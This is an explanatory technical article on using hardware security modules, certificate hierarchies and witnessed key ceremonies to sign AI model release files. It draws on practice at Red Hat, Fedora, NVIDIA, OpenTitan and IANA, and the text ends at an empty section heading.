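# Hardware security modules and key ceremonies for long-lived model release keys

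## What a model release key signs and what the hardware does

A model release key is a private cryptographic key that a publisher of AI models uses to sign the files it releases. Anyone who downloads the files can then check that they came from that publisher and that nobody has altered them since. The files are mostly weights, the numbers that training produces, and users usually get them from a model hub, a website that distributes models from many publishers. Whoever controls the release key can pass off any files as the publisher's, and a publisher that loses the key has to reach every user who relies on it. A publisher that plans to use one key for years can keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and holds private keys and signs on request without releasing them.

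Operating-system and firmware vendors have signed releases with keys kept in secure hardware for decades, but model publishers started later. A common format for signed models dates only from 2025, and a publisher that adopts it still has to choose whether to own the hardware, rent it from a cloud provider, or sign each release with a key that it discards minutes later.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

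In public-key cryptography, the owner of a key pair keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string of bytes that depends on both the key and the data. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits the data. The check fails if even one bit of the data changes, and nobody without the private key can feasibly compute a signature that passes.

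Signing algorithms work on short inputs, so the signer first condenses the data with a cryptographic hash function. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) defines this as a function that maps data of any length to a short digest of fixed length. It must be hard to find two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance) or an input that yields a given digest (preimage resistance). Signatures depend on both properties because if an attacker could build a second model with the same digest as the first, the publisher's signature would be valid for both. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces 32-byte digests.

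The arithmetic shows how little of the data the key ever touches. In ECDSA, a widely used algorithm based on elliptic curves, the private key is a secret whole number $d$. The public key is the point $Q = dG$, where $G$ is a fixed public point on the curve, and nobody knows a feasible way to get from $Q$ back to $d$. To sign a digest $z$, the signer picks a fresh random number $k$, takes $r$ as the horizontal coordinate of the point $kG$, and computes

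$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the number of distinct multiples of $G$. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. A verifier, who has $Q$ but not $d$, computes the point $(z/s)G + (r/s)Q$ and checks that its horizontal coordinate matches $r$. The model enters only through $z$. The formula also explains why a signing device needs a good source of random numbers: anyone who learns a single $k$ can solve the equation for $d$ and has the key.

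A public key is a number that does not identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given person or organisation. A higher authority may certify that authority's own key, and so on up to a root that the verifier already trusts. This arrangement is called a public-key infrastructure, or PKI. A self-signed certificate is signed with the owner's own key, so it helps only if the verifier got it by a route an attacker does not control.

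### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A released model is a directory containing weights, often split across many files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which turns text into the units the model processes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two older methods of signing software do not suit models. If the publisher signs every file separately, someone can combine genuine files from different versions and every signature will still pass. If the publisher signs the directory as one block, a user who needs only part of it has to download and check everything, and a one-line change to a configuration file requires processing the whole block again.

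*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest. It then signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. After a small change, the publisher must sign again but only has to rehash the changed file.

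*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the mechanics. The program can hash portions of very large files separately and in parallel. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, so that the same list always yields the same bytes, and it can compute a root hash, a single digest that other documents use to refer to the whole model. The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, an existing format for claims about software. An envelope joins the statement to its signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever the verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate chain.

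To verify a model, the program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares each hash with the one listed in the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration with Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model, verification succeeded on the signed directory and failed after one configuration file was deleted. A user can also verify a subset of the files, which is useful when a hub offers the same weights in several file formats and the user loads only one.

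OMS specifies what the publisher signs but not which kind of key to use. The publisher can use a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority or a public one, or a short-lived certificate from the signing service Sigstore. The signing tool uses Sigstore by default, and it is the only option that doesn't require the publisher to protect a long-lived key.

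### From 131 gigabytes to 32 bytes

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows an entry from NGC, the company's model catalogue, for a 131.43 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with a badge marking it as signed. To sign the model, a computer at the publisher reads all 131 GB and computes a digest for each file. A manifest listing the digests of forty files would run to a few kilobytes. Hashing the manifest with SHA-256 gives 32 bytes, which are the $z$ in the formula above. (Larger keys usually go with longer digests, of 48 or 64 bytes.) A model ten times the size would have a longer manifest and take far longer to hash, but the private key in the HSM would still operate on one short digest, as it would for a phone app.

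Hashing is the slow part, and it runs on ordinary computers. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time for a SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model on a CPU at several minutes. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards. When they moved the work to a GPU, it ran 1.1 to 30 times faster with SHA-256 and up to 269 times faster with SHA-3. The gain was smaller with SHA-256 because modern CPUs already have special instructions for it.

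How noticeable this delay is depends on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, downloaded 140 GB of test data to a cloud machine, which took about 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more. The separate pass ran at roughly 118 MB a second, close to the rated speed of the machine's disk, so nearly all the extra time went on reading the data again. Kliukovkin measured the user's side, but a publisher does the same hashing and can avoid the second read by hashing files as it writes them.

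The HSM receives only a digest, so it cannot distinguish the model that the publisher approved from a copy with a backdoor. Malware on the release computer could swap a weight file before the hashing, or swap the digest just before the HSM signs it, and the signature would still be valid. Any defence has to come from outside the HSM. The signing tool has a command that computes a model's digest without signing it, so a second person could run it on a second computer and compare the result with the digest in the manifest before anyone unlocks the key.

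The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider can tamper with a model after training ends and before the company publishes it. It recommends signing the model as early as possible and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature can reveal changes made after that point but not earlier tampering.

### What the hardware promises

*Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines an HSM as "a physical computing device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys". An HSM protects a release key in three ways. First, it generates the private key itself, from its own source of randomness, so no earlier copy exists on somebody's laptop. Second, it does not let the key out in readable form. Software can request a signature but not the key, and if the owner allows backups, the key leaves only when encrypted under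 another key (key wrapping). Third, it signs only for callers who prove they are authorised, with a PIN, a smart card or, in some configurations, several people's cards together.

Buyers can get some independent evidence for these properties from FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic devices and software. The current version, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), has four increasingly strict levels and covers eleven areas, including physical security, authentication, self-tests and key handling. atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, describes the requirements for each level. Level 1 requires production-grade components and a logical separation of roles. Level 2 adds an opaque, tamper-evident enclosure and requires operators to authenticate at least by role, such as "administrator". At Level 3, operators must authenticate as individuals,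 and the device must detect when its covers or doors are opened and respond, typically by erasing its keys. Level 4 requires multi-factor authentication and stronger physical protection.

For a long-lived key, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most. A Level 2 device may show on inspection that a thief has opened it, but a Level 3 device should have destroyed the key by then. Level 3 also requires the device to identify individual operators, which matters to any publisher that wants a record of who used the key. The laboratory tests only the device, so a Level 3 rating does not cover how the publisher protects the PIN.

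Anyone can look up a device's certificate in NIST's public database, *Validated Modules*. The version of the standard also matters. Under a NIST rule for US and Canadian federal agencies, certificates for the older version, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and agencies may keep using those devices only in existing systems. The rule doesn't bind model publishers, but one that buys an HSM today and hopes to sell to governments has good reason to ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

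### How the signing tool reaches the key

PKCS#11 is the standard programming interface between ordinary software and an HSM. The manufacturer supplies a library that implements it, and any program that can call the library can list the keys on the device, log in and request a signature.

Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for the company's preview version of the OMS tool, shows that signing with an HSM takes few steps. The user gives a PKCS#11 address instead of the name of a private key file. The address identifies the manufacturer's library, the device (by slot number or label) and the key (by identifier or name). The tool loads the library, logs in with a PIN, finds the key, and gets a signature back. It accepts only elliptic-curve keys on the P-256, P-384 and P-521 curves. The publisher exports the public key once to an ordinary file, and users verify signatures with the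 same command they would use for a key that was never in an HSM. The signature doesn't reveal what kind of device made it, so users who care must rely on the publisher to tell them.

The tool can read the PIN from the address itself or from a file that the address names. An automated release system needs one of these options because no one is there to type the PIN. But any program that can read that file and reach the device can also request signatures, without extracting the private key.

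Several other ways of holding a key look similar from the tool's side and differ a good deal in what they protect against.

An encrypted key file is an ordinary file that a passphrase unlocks. Each time it signs, the software decrypts the private key into the computer's memory, where malware can copy it. Red Hat's documentation also shows a simpler variant for demonstration, a key file with no passphrase. An attacker who has copied a key can sign on any computer for as long as users trust the matching public key. If the key is in an HSM and the attacker has only gained access to the login, they can sign only until somebody cuts off that access, although the signatures they have already made remain valid until the publisher finds a way to invalidate them.

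A USB token is a thumb-sized device that also holds a key and signs without releasing it, usually through PKCS#11. It normally serves one person with one PIN, and many tokens offer no way to back up a key or require a colleague's consent. Some manufacturers sell small HSMs in the same shape, so the distinction is blurred.

A cloud provider's key management service (cloud KMS) can also keep the key in a validated HSM, but the provider holds and runs the device in its own data centres, and the provider's login system controls who may sign. The publisher requests signatures over the network.

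### The limits of a valid signature

A valid signature shows that someone able to use a particular private key signed a particular list of digests, and that the files match the list. The Coalition for Secure AI describes this as a claim that the model has a given digest, "as attested by identity A". It would also like producers to sign claims about how they trained a model or how it scored on a test. OMS can include such claims, but today's signatures mostly cover only the files.

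A signature does not show that the weights are safe. The Coalition acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness; a publisher that unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the resulting model. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif adds that a signature on stored files does not cover the origin of the training data or the answers that a company later serves to its customers.

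A signature also does not show that the right person asked for it. The HSM checks a credential, and a stolen PIN passes that check. The Coalition's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" therefore goes too far. A signature made with a misused key is indistinguishable from one on a proper release, and if a publisher guarded its key badly, that signature would be evidence against it.

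An attacker can exploit a genuine signature, which Kliukovkin describes as proof of "provenance, not intent". Someone who controls the storage from which a company loads its models can substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher, and the check will pass because the publisher did sign those files. The remedy is for the user to specify the expected model and version as well as the expected signer. Kliukovkin lists protection against old versions as an open problem.

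Meta made the Llama model in NVIDIA's catalogue, but users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate. The check therefore shows that NVIDIA published the files, and users have to trust NVIDIA about where the files came from. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users also fetch that certificate from the catalogue's own web service. An attacker who took over the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a user who downloaded all three afresh would not notice. Signing eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor only for users who got the public key some other way or kept a copy from before the attack, although the Coalition writes that it does so "completely".

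### How far signing and checking have got

Publishers now have tools to sign their models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of the model signing software in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. At the time, hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not show users whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had trained. The OMS specification followed in June. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in NGC since March 2025 and says it is the first major hub to do so.

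There is less evidence of model signing elsewhere. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts Google's hub Kaggle among those that have integrated the format, but it goes on to describe an experiment in which the hub automatically signed models as people uploaded them. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, likewise described Google as prototyping. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed building signing into the hubs and into PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main programming frameworks for machine learning, so that saving a model would automatically sign it. This was a plan in 2025. Red Hat still labels its own version of the tool a technology preview.

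Kliukovkin found in 2026 that publishers were signing models, but that companies still verified the signatures manually when loading models into service. One add-on for Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run software across clusters of machines, can check signatures automatically, but only on workloads an administrator has marked for it and only once the files are on disk. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for serving models on Kubernetes, so that a model with a missing or invalid signature would not start. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design when the study appeared. Until checks like this are standard, an attacker who swaps the files in a company's storage bucket often won't need the release key, because nobody at the company is checking the signature.

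## The case for a lasting key in hardware the publisher owns

In 2007 Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to companies, replaced its release key with one created inside an HSM. Cox (2007) explained the change to customers in *New Red Hat Signing Keys*. The old key, in use since 1999, sat on a hard disk under a passphrase. Authorised employees signed packages by running a command and typing the passphrase, so everyone who could sign could also read the key. A dishonest employee could copy it, leave the company and go on signing. Cox thought it more likely that an intruder on the internal network would capture the key and the passphrase. Employees could use the new key but, in Cox's words, "no one can ever get access to the key material itself". If a signer changed jobs, Red Hat could withdraw their access at once and be sure they could sign nothing further.

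CalyxOS (2026), which makes a version of Android, gave much the same reasons for its own move nearly twenty years later. A project that keeps its key in a file cannot find out how many copies exist or who has them. That makes it risky to give the key to a second person, so the project comes to depend on one person. With an HSM, several people can use the key without any of them having a copy.

A key in an HSM can still be copied, because the owner has to export a wrapped (encrypted) backup to recover from a broken device. That backup is only as safe as the wrapping key. CalyxOS split its wrapping key into five shares, any three of which can restore it. It also concedes that an intelligence agency with physical possession of an HSM might be able to extract keys.

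If a signing key is never stolen or lost, the publisher can keep using it, and users can pin it by storing the public key once and rejecting signatures from any other. Red Hat's *Product Signing Keys* lists release key 2, which dates from October 2009 and ships with every major version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) from 6 to 9. Auditors also rely on stable keys. Under a security baseline for RHEL 10, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V 280931* (2026), they compare the fingerprints of the installed keys with those on Red Hat's website and record any mismatch as a failure. Milnes also notes in *Cryptographic Signatures in Fedora* that users can download files from any mirror because Fedora, a community Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, distributes its public keys separately. The same would hold for models, which people copy freely between hubs and company storage.

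Even adding a key can cause trouble. Red Hat created release key 4 in October 2025 and began adding extra signatures to its packages. According to Red Hat's *Cannot install some packages due to a gpg error*, installations then failed for some customers who build system images, because the build tool came with an older list of keys.

Finally, a publisher with its own HSM can sign without depending on a provider's account or uptime, and someone who breaks into a provider can't sign in the publisher's name. In Torizon's *Hardening the software supply chain with a Yubikey*, an engineer at Toradex, which runs an update service for embedded devices, makes this argument against the company's own default of holding customers' signing keys online. The engineer imagines that a customer with 10,000 devices in the field has its cloud account compromised through phishing or a leaked credential. To guard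 against this, the engineer moves the keys to offline hardware that the customer controls.

Fedora's maintainers weighed the alternatives in a 2025 discussion, *The future of artifact signing in Fedora*. One wanted to avoid any service that wasn't open source. Another thought Sigstore could be useful for checking who had published the source code Fedora imports, "but not for signing things ourselves". A publisher that owns its hardware still relies on the HSM's manufacturer, and Linux vendors still need Microsoft's signature on a boot loader before most PCs will start it.

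### Root, intermediate and online signer

A key that signs every release has to be accessible to the release system, which is a bad place for a key that users will pin for ten years. Publishers avoid this problem with a hierarchy of certificates. They generate a root key in a witnessed ceremony, keep it offline, and take it out only to certify the keys below it. Each product line has an intermediate key, usually also offline, which certifies the online signers that sign manifests from day to day. Eove recommends that the root and the offline intermediate each last 30 years, that the intermediate cover only one subdomain, and that the online authority beneath it be valid for as short a time as the owner can manage.

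Users pin only the root. The signature file for a model can include the other two certificates, so the verification program can follow the chain to the root. The publisher can therefore change its online signer every year without asking users to do anything.

| Key that falls | What the attacker can do | What the publisher has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Online signer | Sign any files as releases of one product line, until the publisher cuts off access or, if the key itself leaked, until verifiers stop accepting its certificate | The signer's key and certificate, and the signatures it made on genuine releases |
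| Intermediate | Certify new signers for that product line | The intermediate, every signer below it, and their signatures |
| Offline root | Build a second hierarchy that passes as the publisher's for every product | Everything, including the public key that each user has pinned |

Replacing a model's signatures takes fairly little work. If the publisher still trusts its old manifests, it can sign the same few kilobytes with a new key and post a new signature file, without anyone having to download the weights again. If it revoked the old key before re-signing, however, its genuine releases would fail verification for users. In *Boring Infrastructure*, a plan for a signing service for Arch Linux, Runge (2024) proposes handling a severe breach by re-signing everything in circulation with a different key, then revoking the old one, and finally publishing a list of the affected files.

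The table assumes that verifiers enforce the boundaries between product lines, and many don't. In *Container Signing Initial Proposal*, Milnes (posting as thebeanogamer, 2026) asked whether Fedora could sign its containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) under one root with a separate intermediate for each release, to limit the harm from a stolen key. A developer who works on container signing had already expressed doubts about using certificates for this. A website's certificate is valid only for that site's name, but the certificates for container signatures carry no such limit. Likewise, if a user's program checks only that a chain ends at the model publisher's root, it will accept a language model signed with the key for speech models, so the user has to specify which intermediate or signer to expect.

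Revocation has a similar gap, since a user on a disconnected machine may never learn of it. Short-lived certificates reduce the exposure, but people may keep a model for years. Someone who checks the model after the signer's certificate has expired needs evidence, usually a trusted timestamp, that the publisher signed it while the certificate was valid.

No higher key can revoke the root key, so the publisher has to reach users directly. How hard that is depends on where users keep the public key. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, is an extreme case. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the manufacturer writes the root keys into one-time-programmable memory when it makes the chip. It can assign different keys to different products, but it can't erase what it has already written. Since 2006, Red Hat has created three auxiliary keys and installed their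 public halves on customers' machines in advance, so that it can switch to one if it loses the ability to sign with what it calls its "master hardware keys". A model publisher could do the same by publishing the public halves of two root keys from the start and storing the private halves in different places.

### One release through a signing service

Few publishers give people or build machines direct access to the HSM. Most put a small signing service in front of it, whose only job is to control which requests the HSM processes.

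An ordinary computer first assembles the directory, hashes the files and writes the manifest. *Secure boot signing with Debusine*, by Freexian, a company that maintains old versions of the Linux distribution Debian, gives a good reason for keeping this work away from the key. One of the signing services Freexian considered reusing for Debusine, its system for building and distributing packages, unpacks untrusted packages on the signing side, and the program that does the unpacking has had security flaws. Freexian instead split the job into three tasks. A normal worker extracts the files that need signatures, a dedicated signing worker only signs them, and another normal worker puts the package back together. Model files pose a similar risk because some formats can run code when a program loads them, but a signing worker that receives only the manifest never has to open them.

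The release system then sends a request using its own credential, which gives no access to the HSM. The request specifies the model, the version and the key to use. It should also include the whole manifest, not just the digest. Fedora's original design, on the Fedora Project Wiki, deliberately omits any command that would apply the private key to a bare number, because an attacker could submit numbers chosen to exploit the algorithm. Sending the manifest also lets the receiving service read it and compute the digest itself.

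The next step is a policy check, in which Debusine's signing worker checks with the main server whether the request may use that key. A model publisher could add its own rules, such as requiring a new version number, a manifest with no unexpected file types and a record of a completed safety evaluation.

If the request passes, it waits until enough people approve it. The service then logs in to the HSM, submits the digest and receives the signature. In Runge's plan for Arch, the passphrases for this login never leave the machine attached to the HSM, and administrators change them each time they reconfigure it. An attacker who takes over a build server can request signatures until somebody disconnects that server, but never obtains a login for the HSM.

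Finally, the service records what it signed. CalyxOS has described this step in unusual detail because its developers saw that the person operating the HSM "would still hold significant power" and could sign a malicious app without extracting a key. Their YubiHSM 2 can hold only a short log. They set it to refuse further work when the log is full, so that nobody can sign anything without a record, and then had to write software that copies the entries out after every command. The copies go to an append-only repository, where an automated check confirms that each entry follows from the one before. But the HSM doesn't sign its log, and the entries contain so little information that an investigator would also need every file the project had signed.

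Public logs can be just as sparse. In the Fedora discussion, the developer who works on container signing complained that an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, doesn't include even the name of the image. Model publishers can easily keep a more detailed log that holds each full manifest and the names of the requester and approvers.

### What an approver can check

Szorc's *Remote Code Signing Design and Security Considerations* assumes that every outside server is malicious and will try to make signers sign arbitrary content. Approvers should treat the release computer the same way. The approval screen shows a model's name and a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters, from which an approver can learn no more about the content than the HSM can. If malware controls the computer that produced the digest, it can show every approver the same wrong value, so five approvers who all trust that computer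 give no more protection than one.

The approval is meaningful only if the approver computes the digest independently. When the evaluators finish testing, someone runs the signing tool's digest command on the files they tested and records the result somewhere the release system cannot write. Later, the approver copies the release files to a separate machine that the release system's administrators don't control and runs the same command there. The result must match both the evaluators' record and the request. If an attacker swapped a weight file in shared storage after the evaluation, the approver's digest would still match the request, and only the evaluators' record would expose the change.

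The approver should then sign the digest with a personal token, and the service should count only approvals that carry the digest it is about to send to the HSM. Otherwise an attacker could collect approvals for one manifest and use them to get another signed.

Hashing the 131 GB version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take an approver about 19 minutes at the 118 MB a second that Kliukovkin measured on a cloud machine's disk, plus the time to copy it. The approver must use exactly the same settings as the signer. For example, IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models have users exclude two items that the version-control program Git adds to the directory. An approver who forgot an exclusion like that would get a different digest even if the files were good.

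Software publishers can go further and check the files against their source code. The developers of the Android app FMD advise compiling on several machines and comparing the checksums before signing on an offline computer. Runge has suggested that Arch's service might sign a package only if a set number of build machines produce identical copies of it. Publishers can rarely do this with model weights, because a second training run is very expensive and normally produces slightly different weights. Approvers can confirm that the files are the ones the evaluators tested, but they can't rebuild them to check whether someone tampered with the training. They may be able to repeat the smaller steps after training, such as converting the weights to another file format, if the conversion program always gives the same output.

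Multi-person approval of routine releases is easier to find in designs than in use. Fedora's original threat list includes the idea of making the server wait for requests from two different users, with a question mark beside it. CoreOS, another Linux vendor, built a signing server around the YubiHSM 2 with a separate approval threshold for each key, according to documentation reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *fero*, but archived the project in 2020. At Fedora today, a program called Robosignatory requests most signatures. It signs a file because it fetched the file from a trusted place and received a message to sign it. As thebeanogamer wrote, nothing verifies that Fedora's build system made the file. thebeanogamer wasn't very worried, because an attacker would first have to get past other defences, but thought Fedora should improve the arrangement if it could.

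A publisher of large models has less excuse than a Linux distribution for leaving people out of the signing process. A distribution may sign hundreds of packages in a day, too many to review carefully, but a company that releases a major model every few months can have two people spend an hour on each.

### How Linux vendors hold their keys

In 2007 Red Hat could not buy a system for signing packages with an HSM, so it built one. The system used nCipher's nShield devices, which were validated under FIPS 140-2, and Cox wrote the patches that connected them to the packaging software. Signers logged in with their ordinary company credentials, which made access easy to withdraw. But someone who stole a signer's credentials could also request signatures, and in 2008 an intruder got a few packages signed.

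Red Hat's release keys sign packages directly, without the three-tier hierarchy, and users pin those keys. To limit the damage from a compromised key, Red Hat keeps separate keys for beta versions, development builds and some automated work, and it warns customers not to let their package manager accept one of the automated keys. It does use a hierarchy for Secure Boot, which checks a PC's boot software, and publishes three certificate authorities with eleven numbered signers beneath them. Outsiders can learn which keys exist, when Red Hat created most of them and that the main ones are in hardware. Red Hat has not published how many people must approve a signature, where it keeps the devices or how it backs up the keys. A Red Hat article on package signing describes generating keys inside an HSM and perhaps keeping the signing computers off the internet, but as general practice rather than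 an account of its own systems.

Fedora has published far more about its signing service, Sigul, which has three parts. The client, which is the signer's computer, sends a request to the bridge, a relay that checks the client's certificate and whether its owner is a permitted signer. The bridge passes the request to the vault, the server that holds the keys. The vault accepts no incoming connections, so an intruder on the network has no open port to attack. Instead, it connects to the bridge and waits for requests. The client and the vault communicate through an encrypted session that the bridge can't read, so someone who takes over the bridge can block requests but not change them. According to an older Fedora runbook, *Sigul servers upgrades/reboots*, even administrators can't log in to the vaults over the network in the usual way and have to use a serial or management console.

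The threat list on Fedora's wiki describes the remaining risks. An attacker who controls the vault can wait for a legitimate signer to send a passphrase, then use it to unlock the key. The attacker can also erase the vault's logs, but not the copies the vault sends to another computer. A signer, honest or not, can sign a package without looking at it.

Red Hat seals its keys inside one device, whereas Milnes describes Fedora's keys as encrypted in Sigul's database and protected by a password and by YubiKeys, which are small USB tokens. One device decrypts the key and another makes the signature. Fedora also creates a new key pair for every release, so a stolen key would compromise one version of Fedora, while a thief with Red Hat's release key 2 could sign for products going back to 2010. The drawback is that Fedora must deliver a new public key to users with every release, which suits a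 system that updates itself but would be awkward for models that people download once.

Fedora is replacing Sigul, partly because Sigul depends on an unmaintained software library. The successor, Siguldry, keeps the client, bridge and vault. Sigul sends some traffic between client and vault outside the inner encrypted session, while Siguldry sends all of it inside (docs.rs, *Crate siguldry*). The programme for a June 2026 talk, Flock to Fedora's *Artifact Signing in Fedora* (2026), promised post-quantum and container signatures. In April 2026 Fedora had not yet deployed the new server. A reviewer of Milnes (2026), in *Cryptographic Signatures Documentation*, pointed out that only one small tool from the project was in use, and that it still sent requests to the old Sigul server.

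Freexian uses HSMs only for its high-value keys. A leak of the key for its long-term support packages would affect many customers, while a leaked key for an experimental archive would do little harm. Debusine creates low-value keys automatically, encrypts them in software and stores them in a database. An administrator sets up each high-value key in an HSM by hand, and Debusine stores only its PKCS#11 address. Both kinds of key use the same authorisation check and audit log. Freexian would like to generate HSM keys automatically too, but the devices hold few keys at a time, so it would have to store the keys outside the HSM in wrapped form and load each one when needed. CalyxOS already does this because it uses a different key for each phone model and component.

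A model publisher could divide its keys the same way, using software keys for internal checkpoints and nightly builds and a key held in an HSM for anything it releases to the public. This only works if users' programs never accept the software keys.

### Firmware vendors

NVIDIA publishes a clear example of the three tiers, though for firmware rather than models. Some of its network devices can report hashes of the firmware they are running, and customers compare these with reference values that NVIDIA signs. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the chain behind those signatures: a root authority, a subordinate authority for each product, and a product signer that signs the file of reference values. Each file includes a link to the signer's certificate and the certificate's hash, and NVIDIA puts the root and subordinate certificates on a public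 website. The document covers what a customer needs for verification, but not where NVIDIA keeps the root's private key or who may use it.

OpenTitan's documentation gives more detail about custody, and the project protects keys differently depending on the chip's stage. According to its *Signing Guide*, developers sign software for test and development chips with keys on personal USB tokens. For one production stage, the key is in Google's cloud KMS, and engineers log in with their project accounts to use it. For offline signing, the team prepares the software and computes a SHA-256 digest of each file. They take these to a secure facility, make the signatures there in a ceremony, and bring the signatures back to attach to the files. The guide demonstrates these steps with public test keys in place of the HSM.

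This offline procedure would suit models well because a courier would need to carry only a manifest and a digest into the secure room, and would come out with an elliptic-curve signature of a few hundred bytes at most. The approver would have to do the independent check before the trip, since the weights stay outside.

### Model publishers

NVIDIA has the most extensive public record of signing among model publishers, but its documents differ on which models it signs. Its original announcement covers all of NVIDIA's own models in NGC, while *Model Signature Verification* covers all models published there. An NVIDIA security white paper says only that the company has "started signing" models and aims to cover all of them eventually, though this paper may just be older. Customers can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for the badge in the catalogue.

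All three documents explain how to check a signature, but they don't say how NVIDIA protects the private key or mention an HSM, a quorum or an offline root. The white paper does describe an automatic check that blocks software from publication until it passes a security review, and NVIDIA is extending this check across its AI Enterprise products. The check could serve as the policy step of a signing service, but NVIDIA doesn't connect it with the signing key. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether the certificate for models belongs to a hierarchy like the one it built for firmware, so customers would have to ask.

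Red Hat packages Granite, a family of models from its parent company IBM, as container images and signs them the same way it signs its other products. In Red Hat's verification instructions, users download a product key with the identifier 63405576 and check a Granite 3.1 image against it. Red Hat's list of package keys has the same identifier for release key 3, which was created in September 2024 to sign Red Hat products in general.

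So a Granite image gets whatever protection Red Hat gives its main release keys, probably an HSM, although Red Hat hasn't confirmed that for this key specifically. Sharing the key saves Red Hat from setting up separate custody for models, and customers who already trust the key have nothing new to pin. But somebody who could misuse the key through a model pipeline could also sign operating-system packages with it, and if Red Hat had to revoke it after an incident with a model, its Linux customers would be affected. An intermediate for models would contain such an incident. A Red Hat planning ticket for signing packaged models leaves open whether to use the existing signing infrastructure or build something new.

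IBM chose not to keep a lasting key for the Granite models it signs itself. Users verify them through Sigstore by checking that the signer logged in with a particular IBM email address.

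## How a key ceremony works, step by step

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for generating, copying, using or destroying a high-value key. A publisher with an offline root needs a long ceremony once, to create the root, and a shorter one each time the root certifies another key. The HSM does the cryptography in seconds. Participants spend most of the day collecting evidence, because nobody can tell from a public key whether someone kept a second copy of the private key.

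The best-documented ceremonies protect the root key of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. DNS answers can carry signatures, and software checks them through a chain of keys that ends at the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a branch of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the root key offline and has held witnessed ceremonies since 2010. A separate company, Verisign, runs the online signer. The root key signs only keys, and Verisign's keys sign all the other records at the top level of the DNS, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). A model publisher would divide the work the same way, though probably inside one company.

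CCAT's *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook* describes a much smaller ceremony, in which two people at an astronomical observatory set up a certificate authority using an offline laptop and two USB-sized HSMs.

### The script, the people and the room

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the operations team writes a script for each ceremony that sets out every step for every role. Everyone in the room can follow it, so someone is likely to notice if the operator omits a command or adds one. A witness records any departure from the script as an exception. In *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021), the regional internet registry APNIC recommends a stricter rule for the opening checks, under which the participants stop if they have any reason to doubt the state of the HSM.

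A rehearsal reveals problems before the real ceremony. CCAT tells its operators not to improvise, yet its notes on an April 2026 run describe "extensive trial and error" before the signing software accepted the key's PKCS#11 address. A practice run on spare devices would have exposed the problem when nothing was at stake. Even a well-rehearsed ceremony is long. The May 2022 ceremony involved 14 people, took six hours and had a 54-page script, according to Filip, one of IANA's custodians.

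IANA divides the work to limit what one dishonest insider can do. A ceremony administrator carries out the steps, an internal witness checks them, and two safe controllers each know the combination of one safe. The custodians who unlock the HSM, called crypto officers, are volunteers from the internet's technical community. They don't work for ICANN or Verisign, and no contract obliges them to attend. Each site has seven officers, and a ceremony needs three of them, but according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the organisers always try to get at least four in case one can't perform their role. An outside auditor and a representative of Verisign also attend.

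The room protects the key between ceremonies, and nobody may be in it alone. It contains a locked cage with two safes, as in the original plan, *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010). One safe holds the HSMs, and the other holds deposit boxes containing the officers' smart cards. Officers take home only a metal key to their own box, which also needs a second key that the administrator keeps. Someone who stole an officer's key would still need the administrator's key and a way past the guards and into the safe.

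The cards' PIN adds no protection, because IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 on every card. No officer can hold up a ceremony by forgetting it, but anyone who gets hold of three cards and an HSM can use the root key. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, writes in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace a key that it knows someone has accessed.

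### The offline computer and the HSM

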